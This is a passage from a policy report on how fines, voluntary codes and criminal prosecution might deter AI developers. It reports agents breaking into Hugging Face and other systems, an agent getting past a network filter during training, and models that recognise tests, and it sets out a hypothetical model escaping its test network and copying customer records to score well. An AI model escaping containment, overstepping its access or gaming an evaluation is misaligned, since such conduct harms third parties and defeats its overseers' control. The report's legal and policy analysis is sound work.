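Only the combination had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. The correlation was 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending. Studies that followed companies over time should be more informative, but Simpson and colleagues had only two on punitive sanctions to average, and the result was slightly negative and not significant.

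Studies of punitive sanctions reported larger deterrent effects when they lacked statistical controls. Simpson and colleagues suggest that part of the apparent effect of punishment may come from damage to a company's reputation. A later review, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), analysed 80 effects from 58 studies. Among single strategies, only regulatory policy deterred offending by companies, and this effect did not appear in every type of study.

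These averages do not show that fines fail. Many rest on fewer than ten studies, and regulators tend to punish the worst companies, so punishment and offending can be correlated even where punishment works. In their study of paper mills, Shimshack and Ward say that earlier plant-level studies of environmental enforcement had looked only at the plant the regulator acted against. Such studies will miss most of the effect if neighbouring plants improve as well.

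For AI, the reviews are most useful as a warning against relying on the two-thirds figure, which comes from one industry. They also give some support to combining fines with audits and inspections, as Illinois will do, but that evidence comes from one-time comparisons.

### Record fines on Facebook and Meta

Large technology companies resemble AI developers more closely than paper mills do, but nobody has studied their fines as carefully. In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating a 2012 privacy order. It was the largest privacy penalty any country had imposed, and equaled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. When news of the settlement leaked on 12 July, Facebook's shares rose nearly 2%, adding about $10 billion to its market value, twice the penalty.

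Share prices move when events differ from what investors expected. Facebook had told investors in April that it might have to pay up to $5 billion, so its share price already reflected most of the loss, and the settlement removed the risk of something worse. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the penalty was too small, as critics claimed. It does suggest that investors did not expect the accompanying order to damage Facebook's advertising business, but a regulator can learn very little from it about how Facebook's engineers handled personal data afterwards.

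The order also required a privacy committee on the board and regular certifications from the chief executive, so any later improvement could have come from those requirements rather than the fine. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with this order either, which it disputed. If the allegation is right, even a $5 billion fine did not secure full compliance from a company that could easily pay it.

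The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, but national authorities in 27 countries enforce it. In *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou (2025) argues that this divided enforcement has produced inconsistent decisions and limited deterrence. Zhou compares legal structures and cases, and does not measure whether companies treat personal data better.

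One of Zhou's cases concerns Meta's advertising. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Meta changed its terms of service and argued that using people's data to target advertisements was part of its contract with them, so it did not need their separate consent. Ireland's regulator was inclined to accept this, but other national authorities objected, and the board that coordinates them overruled Ireland. Ireland then fined Meta €390 million in January 2023, after Meta had used the contract argument for more than four and a half years. A few months later, Meta switched to a different legal justification and went on showing targeted advertisements.

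Courts have overturned some of the largest fines. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The European Commission will face similar arguments if it fines an AI developer under Article 101 of the AI Act, because it must show intent or negligence. It will not face disagreements between national regulators, because it alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

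### The Italian fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes it as the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first establishing a legal basis, and had not told people enough about it. It also faulted OpenAI for not checking users' ages and for not reporting a March 2023 data breach in which some users could see the titles of other people's conversations.

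The fine cannot explain the main changes OpenAI made, because the changes came first. The Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023. Within weeks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way for users to keep their data out of training, and age checks. The fine followed about 20 months later.

The ban is the most obvious cause, since OpenAI could not serve Italian users until it satisfied the regulator. But regulators in Spain, France, Poland and Germany also opened investigations that spring, and any of them could have imposed a large fine. The breach had also worried customers, and OpenAI may already have planned some of the changes in order to sell ChatGPT to businesses.

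The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Reuters' *Un tribunal italien annule l'amende de 15 millions d'euros*. The court's reasons concerned which regulator should have handled the case, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. A law firm's analysis, ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), explains that under the GDPR a company's main European regulator is the one in the country where it has its main establishment. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante adopted its decision. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the case at that point, even though the alleged breaches were older.

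OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal and won on the first, so the court did not consider the other nine. ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland's regulator to take up the allegations. Three years after the data breach, Italy had no fine to collect and no ruling on whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI is a poor test of whether paying a fine changes a company's conduct, because OpenAI contested it from the beginning and a court suspended it after three months. The amount might also have been too small to matter much. OpenAI argued that it far exceeded the company's Italian revenue at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026), but it is less than four hours of OpenAI's worldwide revenue at the rate for the third quarter of 2026.

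Irish regulators have since got two other AI companies to change their conduct without fining them. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train language models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. When it resumed nearly a year later, it gave users clearer notices and better ways to object, and removed some identifying details from the data. In August 2024 the regulators asked the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

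Both are real changes in conduct. The most likely cause is the regulator's power to block the training itself. The threat of a later fine may also have contributed, as may Meta's wish for a clear legal opinion before spending money on training. European regulators gave it that opinion in December 2024. Every comparable company faced the same pressure, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

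### Clearview AI and the fines nobody collected

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool to search them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The company has no office in the EU and did not cooperate, and there is no public record of it paying any of the €90.5 million. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said Clearview did not seem to have changed its conduct after the earlier ones. The authority also said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb complained that European authorities had still found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

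The regulators detected Clearview's breach and fined it, but the chance that it would pay was close to zero. Clearview has said that it has no customers in the EU. The fines may have kept it out of that market, but it might also have stayed away because European police forces were already wary of its tool, or because it had enough business in America.

Fines are much easier to collect from frontier developers than from Clearview. OpenAI and Anthropic have subsidiaries and many paying customers in Europe, and would lose that business if they ignored a final judgment. Clearview is a better guide to a developer that publishes its weights from a country where European and American courts have no reach. Such a developer could refuse to pay, and people in Europe could go on using the model.

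### Signing the code and publishing frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way for providers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

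These companies signed the code a year before the Commission could fine anyone under Article 101, but they knew the date was coming. A signatory gets a simpler way to show that it complies, and perhaps a more lenient regulator. A company may also have signed to reassure European customers, or because the code required little that it wasn't already doing. Google and OpenAI might have signed for any of these reasons.

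Signing the code seems by itself to predict very little about a developer's conduct. Meta refused to sign, which allows a rough comparison, though companies chose for themselves whether to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose agents broke into other organisations in 2026, had both signed. That does not show that the code failed, because signatories may look harder for incidents and disclose more of them. Meanwhile, Meta held back one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

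Safety frameworks are similarly hard to attribute to fines. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The law, with its fines, very probably explains the timing of those two documents, but the leading developers had adopted safety frameworks before any law required them, under pressure from governments, staff and each other.

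OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project suggests that SB 53 changed little inside the company. OpenAI says its new framework explains how its practices align with the rules. If so, the threat of a fine led OpenAI to describe what it was already doing. That description is somewhat useful, because the Midas Project could compare it with what OpenAI released and find a discrepancy. But to show that SB 53 had made models safer, someone would have to find a test that OpenAI now runs and would otherwise have skipped.

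### Obeying only the letter of the law

A company can respond to a threatened fine by rearranging its business so that the rule no longer applies. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion in which the company saves money by obeying the text of the law while defeating its purpose. They apply the idea to the AI Act and sort the possible tactics by how much of the law a company escapes.

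The most ambitious tactic is to avoid being covered by the law at all. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified. A company selling AI might add a human reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends, and argue that the product is not autonomous enough to be an "AI system" under the Act. People tend to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, so the reviewer may do little to reduce the danger.

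A company that cannot escape a law may claim an exemption from it. Japan used an exemption for scientific research to kill about 330 whales a year. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and relaxes some duties for open-source models. A developer could label a model as research while using what it learns to build commercial products.

The mildest tactic is to move into a category with lighter rules. Chrysler designed a small car so that American environmental rules treated it as a light truck. The import tax was higher on light trucks, so Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats. For frontier developers, the tempting boundary is the computing threshold, and a strong model like o1-mini can stay below it.

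Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for a single system and add as much as 17% to development costs. They argue that high costs encourage companies to escape the rules, while heavy fines encourage them to do so within the letter of the law. A larger fine could therefore lead companies to find better legal workarounds instead of making safer models. Because the Act was new when they wrote, they had few real cases to draw on, so their taxonomy describes what companies could do without measuring how often they do it.

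In the neighbouring field of data protection, Meta changed its terms before the GDPR took effect but continued to show users advertisements. Regulators needed years to decide that the new terms did not do what Meta claimed. Simpson and colleagues mention research on similar "creative" compliance in other industries, and speculate that beyond some point more regulation may provoke defiance.

The paper mills had fewer ways to appear compliant without changing their conduct, because their permits set numerical limits on the pollutants leaving each pipe. Relabelling the waste would not have helped a mill meet those limits. An AI law could come closer to this by requiring specific results, for example that no agent reach the open internet from a test environment without authorisation. A developer could still dispute what counts as unauthorised, but it could not comply just by publishing a policy.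 It might stop looking for escapes, though, so the law would also have to require monitoring.

### The training pauses of 2026

Developers took their most costly safety measures of 2026 without first being fined. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, announced on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

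OpenAI paused training again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

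These pauses changed what the companies did, and they almost certainly cost far more than the $1 million California could have fined them for a violation. The companies paused without being fined, but they still faced the threat of fines. By early August the Commission could fine model providers, and state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve evidence. A company that carried on as before would have looked reckless to any judge later setting a penalty.

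There are simpler explanations. Engineers who do not know how an agent escaped have good reason to stop until they find out, whatever the law requires. The companies could expect claims from the organisations their agents had attacked, and business customers would want assurance that they wouldn't be attacked too. Anthropic was months away from selling shares to the public. Both companies also had reason to fear that another attack would lead Congress to pass a much stricter law.

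Every large developer faced the new European fines from August, but the known training pauses were at the two companies whose agents had attacked others. This weakly suggests that the incidents, and the trouble they brought, mattered more than a general fear of fines. It doesn't show how much the companies were moved by concern about safety and how much by concern about being sued.

The public also knows about these pauses mainly from the companies themselves. OpenAI's first pause did not prevent the escape on 20 September, so a pause does not prove that later testing is safer. More importantly, all of these measures came after something had gone wrong. A fine for skipping precautions is meant to make a company act before its agents attack anyone, and the pauses are no evidence that developers will do that on their own.

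### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, used to include a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). No law obliged Anthropic to keep the old promise, so it faced no legal penalty for dropping it. The change drew some criticism, including an article in the newsletter Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*.

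Competition is the obvious explanation, and the new wording points to it directly. But a company can also sincerely believe that pausing alone makes the world less safe because it lets a less careful rival take the lead. Both explanations predict the same change, so outsiders can't easily tell them apart.

The law itself may have contributed. Less than eight weeks earlier, SB 53 had begun to penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, and European fines were due in August. A lawyer reviewing Anthropic's promises would have had reason to remove any that the company might not keep. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the timing could be a coincidence. But a law that punishes broken promises should be expected to lead some companies to withdraw promises they might not keep.

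A $1 million fine for breaking the promise would probably not have stopped Anthropic from abandoning it. A company that believed it would lose the lead by pausing would pay the fine or, more likely, change the promise first, as SB 53 allows. The promise was also an unreliable guide to conduct, since Anthropic paused its riskier training six months after abandoning the promise.

A legislature that wants such promises to last has to regulate how companies withdraw them. It could require 90 days' public notice before a weaker framework takes effect, and hold every model already in training to the older version. A developer could still weaken its framework, but not as soon as following it became burdensome. These rules would give developers even more reason to promise little at the start, so they would work only if the state also set a minimum standard.

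## Deciding when to prosecute companies or executives

A prosecution can put an executive in prison, but the prosecutor usually has to prove what a particular person knew or intended. Criminal law therefore suits lies, concealment and open defiance of an order much better than damage that nobody at the company wanted. By early December 2026 there was no public record of criminal charges against a frontier developer over what its model did, although Florida was investigating OpenAI.

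### What a conviction adds to a fine

A company can raise a manager's pay to make up for a fine, but he has to serve a prison sentence himself. A 10% chance of two years in prison would matter even to a manager who plans to collect his launch bonus and leave before the state brings a case.

A conviction can harm a company much more than the sentence does. American agencies can bar a company from federal contracts after a conviction for fraud or similar offences, and business customers may leave. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost most of its clients after prosecutors charged it in 2002 with obstructing the Enron investigation. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist. Prosecutors may hesitate to risk similar damage to an AI developer whose models the government uses.

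Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct. A court can also put a convicted company on probation and order it to build a compliance programme under supervision. Slabe points out that Hugging Face chose to repair the damage with OpenAI instead of suing, which made sense for a smaller company that depends on the larger ones. A prosecutor can act without the victim suing, but so could California, whose civil suit also asks for orders to change OpenAI's practices. Public condemnation is therefore the clearer advantage of prosecution.

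Criminal investigators also have stronger powers. If a judge finds probable cause, investigators can search offices and take computers instead of relying on the company to choose what to hand over. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A company would find it harder to limit what investigators see if they had a search warrant. Prosecutors can also offer leniency to a junior employee who testifies against managers.

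### What a prosecution costs

A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. Suppose the state would win a civil case 70% of the time and a criminal case on the same facts 30% of the time. Leaving aside the deterrent effect of prison and stigma, a criminal fine would then have to be about 2.3 times as large as a civil one to deter equally.

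Proving a state of mind is hard in a large company. One engineer may know about a weakness, a manager unaware of it may set the launch date, and an executive may sign the safety report in good faith. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew. But many crimes require intent, which combined knowledge doesn't establish.

Criminal cases can also slow civil ones. Employees who fear prosecution can refuse to answer questions, and a judge may pause the civil suit until the criminal case ends. If prosecutors opened a case over the Hugging Face attack, California could find it harder to question OpenAI's engineers under oath.

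If a crime requires that a manager knew about a risk, managers also have a reason to avoid finding out. They may tell staff to raise risks by phone rather than in writing, or to send every safety review through a lawyer so that the company can claim it is confidential. The developer's engineers then have worse information when they try to fix problems.

### Whose crime is a model's break-in?

Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills on a network that should have no link to the internet. The model finds a way out, breaks into another company's systems and copies its customer records because they help it score well on the test. No employee intended this. Ten days earlier, an engineer had warned the head of testing in writing that the network might have a gap, but the head of testing had decided to look into it after the next launch.

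A person who did what the model did could go to prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. A model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor needs another defendant.

American law holds a company responsible for its employees' crimes, but prosecutors can choose whether to charge it, according to Mondaq. The prosecutor must find an employee who committed the crime, then show that he was doing his job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. In the example, the case fails at the first step because the head of testing was careless but didn't intend to enter anyone's computers.

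The prosecutor might argue that he was wilfully blind, meaning that he believed a fact was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Postponing a check probably doesn't meet that standard. Even if it did, wilful blindness counts only as knowledge, and the law's break-in offences generally require intentional access.

English law is narrower, though Parliament has recently widened it. According to Slabe, liability depends on whether the person who acted was a senior manager acting within his authority. The case in the example would fail in England for the same reason as in America. But if a junior tester deliberately let the model attack the other company to improve its score, an American court could convict the developer, while an English one probably couldn't, because the tester isn't a senior manager.

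The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the AI and benefits from it. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were. Diamantis would also infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks such patterns would be hard to prove. The single break-in in the example might not count as a pattern, but OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control might, depending on how serious they were.

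In November 2026, enforcement staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which polices American energy markets, took the position that relying on AI is neither a defence to market manipulation nor a way to avoid proof of intent, according to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). The law firm expects the commission to blame a company even if its software chose the trades. The guidance covers civil enforcement and leaves open whose intent a criminal court would examine.

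### An offence of failing to prevent harm

British courts can convict a company for failing to prevent someone else's crime. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, prosecutors must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The law puts this burden on the organisation because it holds the evidence.

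The existing offence wouldn't cover the example, since the model isn't a person and didn't commit fraud. Slabe proposes a version for AI. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company developed and deployed the system, including for internal use. It wouldn't have to prove knowledge or intent. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

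In the example, the outcome of the trial would depend on the engineer's message, because the developer would have to explain why it ran the test for ten days after being warned about the network. Without the warning, it could have a good defence if it had inspected the network and monitored the model. A legislature would need to state that testing counts as internal use and that copying customer records can be serious enough to pass the threshold, because otherwise the developer could win before anyone examined its safeguards.

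The word "reasonable" is the weak point because nobody has settled how a developer should contain a model that tries to escape. A jury would therefore judge a developer's precautions in hindsight. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Because the company would carry the burden of proof, a careful developer could lose a close case. A regulator could reduce that risk by publishing containment standards and letting compliance count strongly in the company's favour.

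Slabe would not convict careful companies. Slabe has some sympathy for Gabriel Weil's argument for strict liability in claims for damages, but criminal convictions on the same basis would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to carry, and could deter useful work. Slabe also accepts that offences of this kind rarely produce convictions, and values them mainly for changing what companies do beforehand.

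Congress has used a related approach with banks, which commit a crime if they wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure in 2024. A similar law for AI could make it a crime to wilfully run dangerous tests without a required containment programme, whether or not a model escaped. The developer in the example probably wouldn't be convicted over one message about one gap, but it might be if it had ignored warnings for years.

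### Executives who should have stopped it

In 1971 and 1972 inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain. Its president, John Park, said he had left food sanitation to people he trusted. A jury convicted him anyway, and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975), reasoning that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. The prosecution didn't have to prove that he intended the violation or took part in it. An officer has a defence if he was powerless to prevent the violation.

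Courts have used this doctrine mainly for food and drug offences, and no frontier-AI law contains it. If Congress added it, the head of testing in the example would be the obvious defendant, since he could have closed the gap. A chief executive might also be guilty if he controlled the testing schedule. A security chief who tried to stop the test but was overruled would have a defence.

Sentences under this doctrine are usually light, but prison is possible. Two executives of an Iowa egg company were each sentenced to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. A short sentence that is easy to impose can deter as much as a long one that is hard to impose. A 50% chance of three months in prison averages about six weeks, slightly more than a 1% chance of ten years does. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court presumes a crime requires fault when the penalty and stigma are severe,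 so legislators can't simply lengthen the sentence as well.

### Signing a false statement

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company to certify its periodic financial reports. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful. An AI law could similarly require executives to certify that a test network has no link to the internet.

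In the example, the head of testing could be prosecuted if he signed that statement after reading the engineer's warning, even if the model never escaped, but a chief executive who hadn't heard of it would be innocent. The certificate should therefore describe the checks as well as the conclusion. If an executive has to state that he asked the engineers about known gaps and read their answers, he must either learn of the warning or lie about having asked.

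The first chief executive to stand trial under this provision was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Early versions of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Critics said this could send people to prison for misjudging a new technology, though perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties before the final vote. Lying to a federal agency about something important is already a felony, so a deliberately false incident report under the proposed FRONTIER Act could lead to prison without a new criminal provision.

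The table varies the facts of the example. The last three rows assume that a legislature has extended the rule to AI.

| Route | Nobody knew of the gap | The head of testing ignored a warning | A junior tester aimed the model deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's crime (US) | No conviction | Probably none | Company guilty |
| Senior manager's crime (England) | No conviction | Probably none | Company probably not guilty |
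| Failure to prevent harm | Depends on the precautions | Company probably guilty | Depends on supervision of the tester |
| Responsible officer | Officer possibly guilty | Head of testing probably guilty | Officer possibly guilty |
| False certification | No conviction | Guilty if he signed | Guilty only if the signer knew |

### Criminal law aimed at AI so far

The clearest existing crime is wilfully breaking American export controls, which can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. An honest mistake about the rules is normally a civil matter. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in early December that his department had "multiple investigations into the illegal sale of chips" but none into Nvidia, which makes most of them, according to The New Republic's *Todd Blanche Shrugs at Idea of Investigating Nvidia as Scandal Grows*. Export controls can apply to models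 as well as chips, as an order of June 2026 showed, but they don't cover a model that breaks into a company in the same country.

Florida is testing a much broader theory of criminal liability in its investigation of OpenAI, which Attorney General James Uthmeier opened in April 2026 over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Prosecutors say the accused gunman asked ChatGPT about weapons and ammunition, and that it told him when the student union would be busiest. Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) notes that no court has established these claims.

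*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on a state law that makes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as guilty as the person who commits it. The office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to harm themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police, along with lists of who its managers were on three dates. These documents could show that OpenAI handled threats carelessly, but Florida courts generally require an aider to intend the crime, and it is hard to imagine that any OpenAI employee wanted the shooting to happen.

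Uthmeier seems to recognise the gap, because he proposed a new law on 8 September. CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that it would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that plays a part in a crime, including companies with "practical control" over its design, training or safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in Florida. Uthmeier conceded that "you can't lock up a company", but said his office was examining what executives knew, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

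The Capitolist (2026) reported that Uthmeier's office hadn't specified what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. If the law required intent, it would add little to the existing rule on aiding a crime. If it required no proof of knowledge or intent, a company could be guilty whenever a user got criminal help from its chatbot, however good its safeguards. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* adds that Uthmeier hasn't explained how a prosecutor would decide that a chatbot had "participated" in a crime. The legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027.

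The federal government might contest such a law. In January 2026 the Department of Justice, complaining of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", set up a team to challenge state AI laws (*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). That team is now part of the department's Super Intelligence Task Force. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI (MeriTalk, *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*).

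Blanche created the new task force on 13 October and the department announced it on 5 November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, especially misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Federal prosecutors should notify the task force before they bring charges if it asks them to. The National Law Review predicts that this will slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the memo bars the task force from slowing cases and lets prosecutors skip the notice in an emergency.

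On 3 December the Department of Justice published guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' compliance programmes. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that unplanned AI behaviour doesn't by itself create criminal liability, and that prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. They may give a company credit for a sound programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detected and reported it. Merely instructing a model to follow the law isn't enough to show that a programme works. In the department's announcement (Department of Justice, 2026), task force co-chair Stephen Weiss urged companies to limit what their agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing.

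Federal prosecutors would therefore probably not charge the developer in the example, particularly if it reported the break-in quickly. The guidance creates no new legal duties, so running a poor programme is illegal only if a statute requires a better one.

### Volkswagen, Boeing and Upper Big Branch

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. A judge there sentenced one engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years. US prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany, which doesn't normally extradite its citizens to the United States. A German court convicted four other former managers and engineers in May 2025, almost ten years after Volkswagen's admission.

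Volkswagen stopped selling diesel passenger cars in America, and an independent monitor certified its new compliance programme in 2020. The convictions don't fully explain these changes, because the affair cost the company more than €30 billion in total and regulators began testing cars on the road. AI developers face a related difficulty, since some models can recognise when they are being tested. If a developer deliberately trained a model to behave well only in tests, prosecutors could point to intent, which is missing when a model escapes by accident.

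Boeing avoided a conviction after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2021, prosecutors charged it with conspiring to deceive the aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, mostly to its airline customers, and improved its compliance programme. The only person they charged was a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

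Two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, and in 2025 the department dropped the case in return for further payments and spending on safety. A government will find it hard to carry out a threat to prosecute a company it depends on for aircraft, and the same could be true of a company that supplies its AI.

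The clearest example of prosecutors successfully pursuing a chief executive comes from coal mining. An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010. Prosecutors first convicted the mine's security chief and a superintendent, and then a senior manager from elsewhere in the company, who testified against the chief executive, Don Blankenship. In 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully break safety rules, a misdemeanour, but acquitted him of the more serious charges. He served one year, the maximum sentence for a misdemeanour.

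American coal mining deaths fell from 48 in 2010 to about a dozen in 2015, but Blankenship wasn't convicted until December of that year. Inspectors had become stricter after the explosion, and the industry was shrinking. The company that bought Massey had also agreed to spend at least $80 million on safety to avoid prosecution. These cases provide no stronger evidence of deterrence than the Campbell review, which found that punitive sanctions had no significant average effect. They do show that prosecutors can convict senior people when subordinates cooperate and the law forbids specific conduct.

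### Scapegoats, talent and candour

Critics of individual liability worry that companies will hand over junior staff. At Boeing, a pilot was charged over software that many people had worked on, but no executive above him was. Prosecutors can address this by starting with junior employees and offering them leniency for evidence about their managers, as they did at Massey. A legislature can also specify which executive is responsible for each safety duty, so that he can't later say it was someone else's job. The law must also give that executive the power to stop a test, so that he isn't made a scapegoat for decisions he couldn't control.

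Some researchers might move abroad to avoid the risk of prison. The risk would have to be large to outweigh the pay, computing power and colleagues available in the United States, and food and drug companies still find executives despite the *Park* doctrine. Moving wouldn't fully protect anyone who kept selling to Americans, although Winterkorn's case shows how hard it can be to bring a defendant to court from abroad. It is more likely that good people will refuse to be heads of safety. Limiting prison to deliberate breaches and lies would make them less likely to refuse.

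The threat of prosecution may make companies less candid. Federal mine inspectors said that Massey recorded some hazards at its Upper Big Branch mine in internal production reports but left them out of the official safety log. Volkswagen employees deleted thousands of documents when they expected an investigation. AI regulators depend heavily on what developers write down about their own models, because outsiders can't observe the training.

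American pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. An AI law could similarly bar prosecutors from using an engineer's prompt safety report against the engineer. The law shouldn't protect a manager who ignores the report, since a company could then collect warnings without acting on them.

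The choice of offence also affects what people put in writing. If guilt depends on knowledge, the head of testing in the example would prefer that the engineer had never sent the message. An offence of failing to prevent harm gives the developer a reason to keep records of its inspections and repairs, because it needs them to defend itself. It would still be reluctant to record a risk it hadn't fixed. A legislature could reduce that reluctance by requiring developers to log every safety warning and their response to it, and by making it a crime to destroy or falsify the log.

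## Finding the legal power to hold back a model

Congress has never passed a law that lets the government stop a model's release because the model is dangerous. In June 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless made Anthropic withdraw two models by treating access to them as an export.

A developer can hold back a model by choice or because a government asks. A government with the right legal powers can also forbid a release in advance or suspend a model already on sale. These routes overlap, since a developer may agree to a request mainly to avoid an order.

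### Delays that developers choose

A company needs no legal authority to keep its own product off the market. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners, through the Project Glasswing programme, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service analysis. The public got its first model of that class, Fable 5, about two months later.

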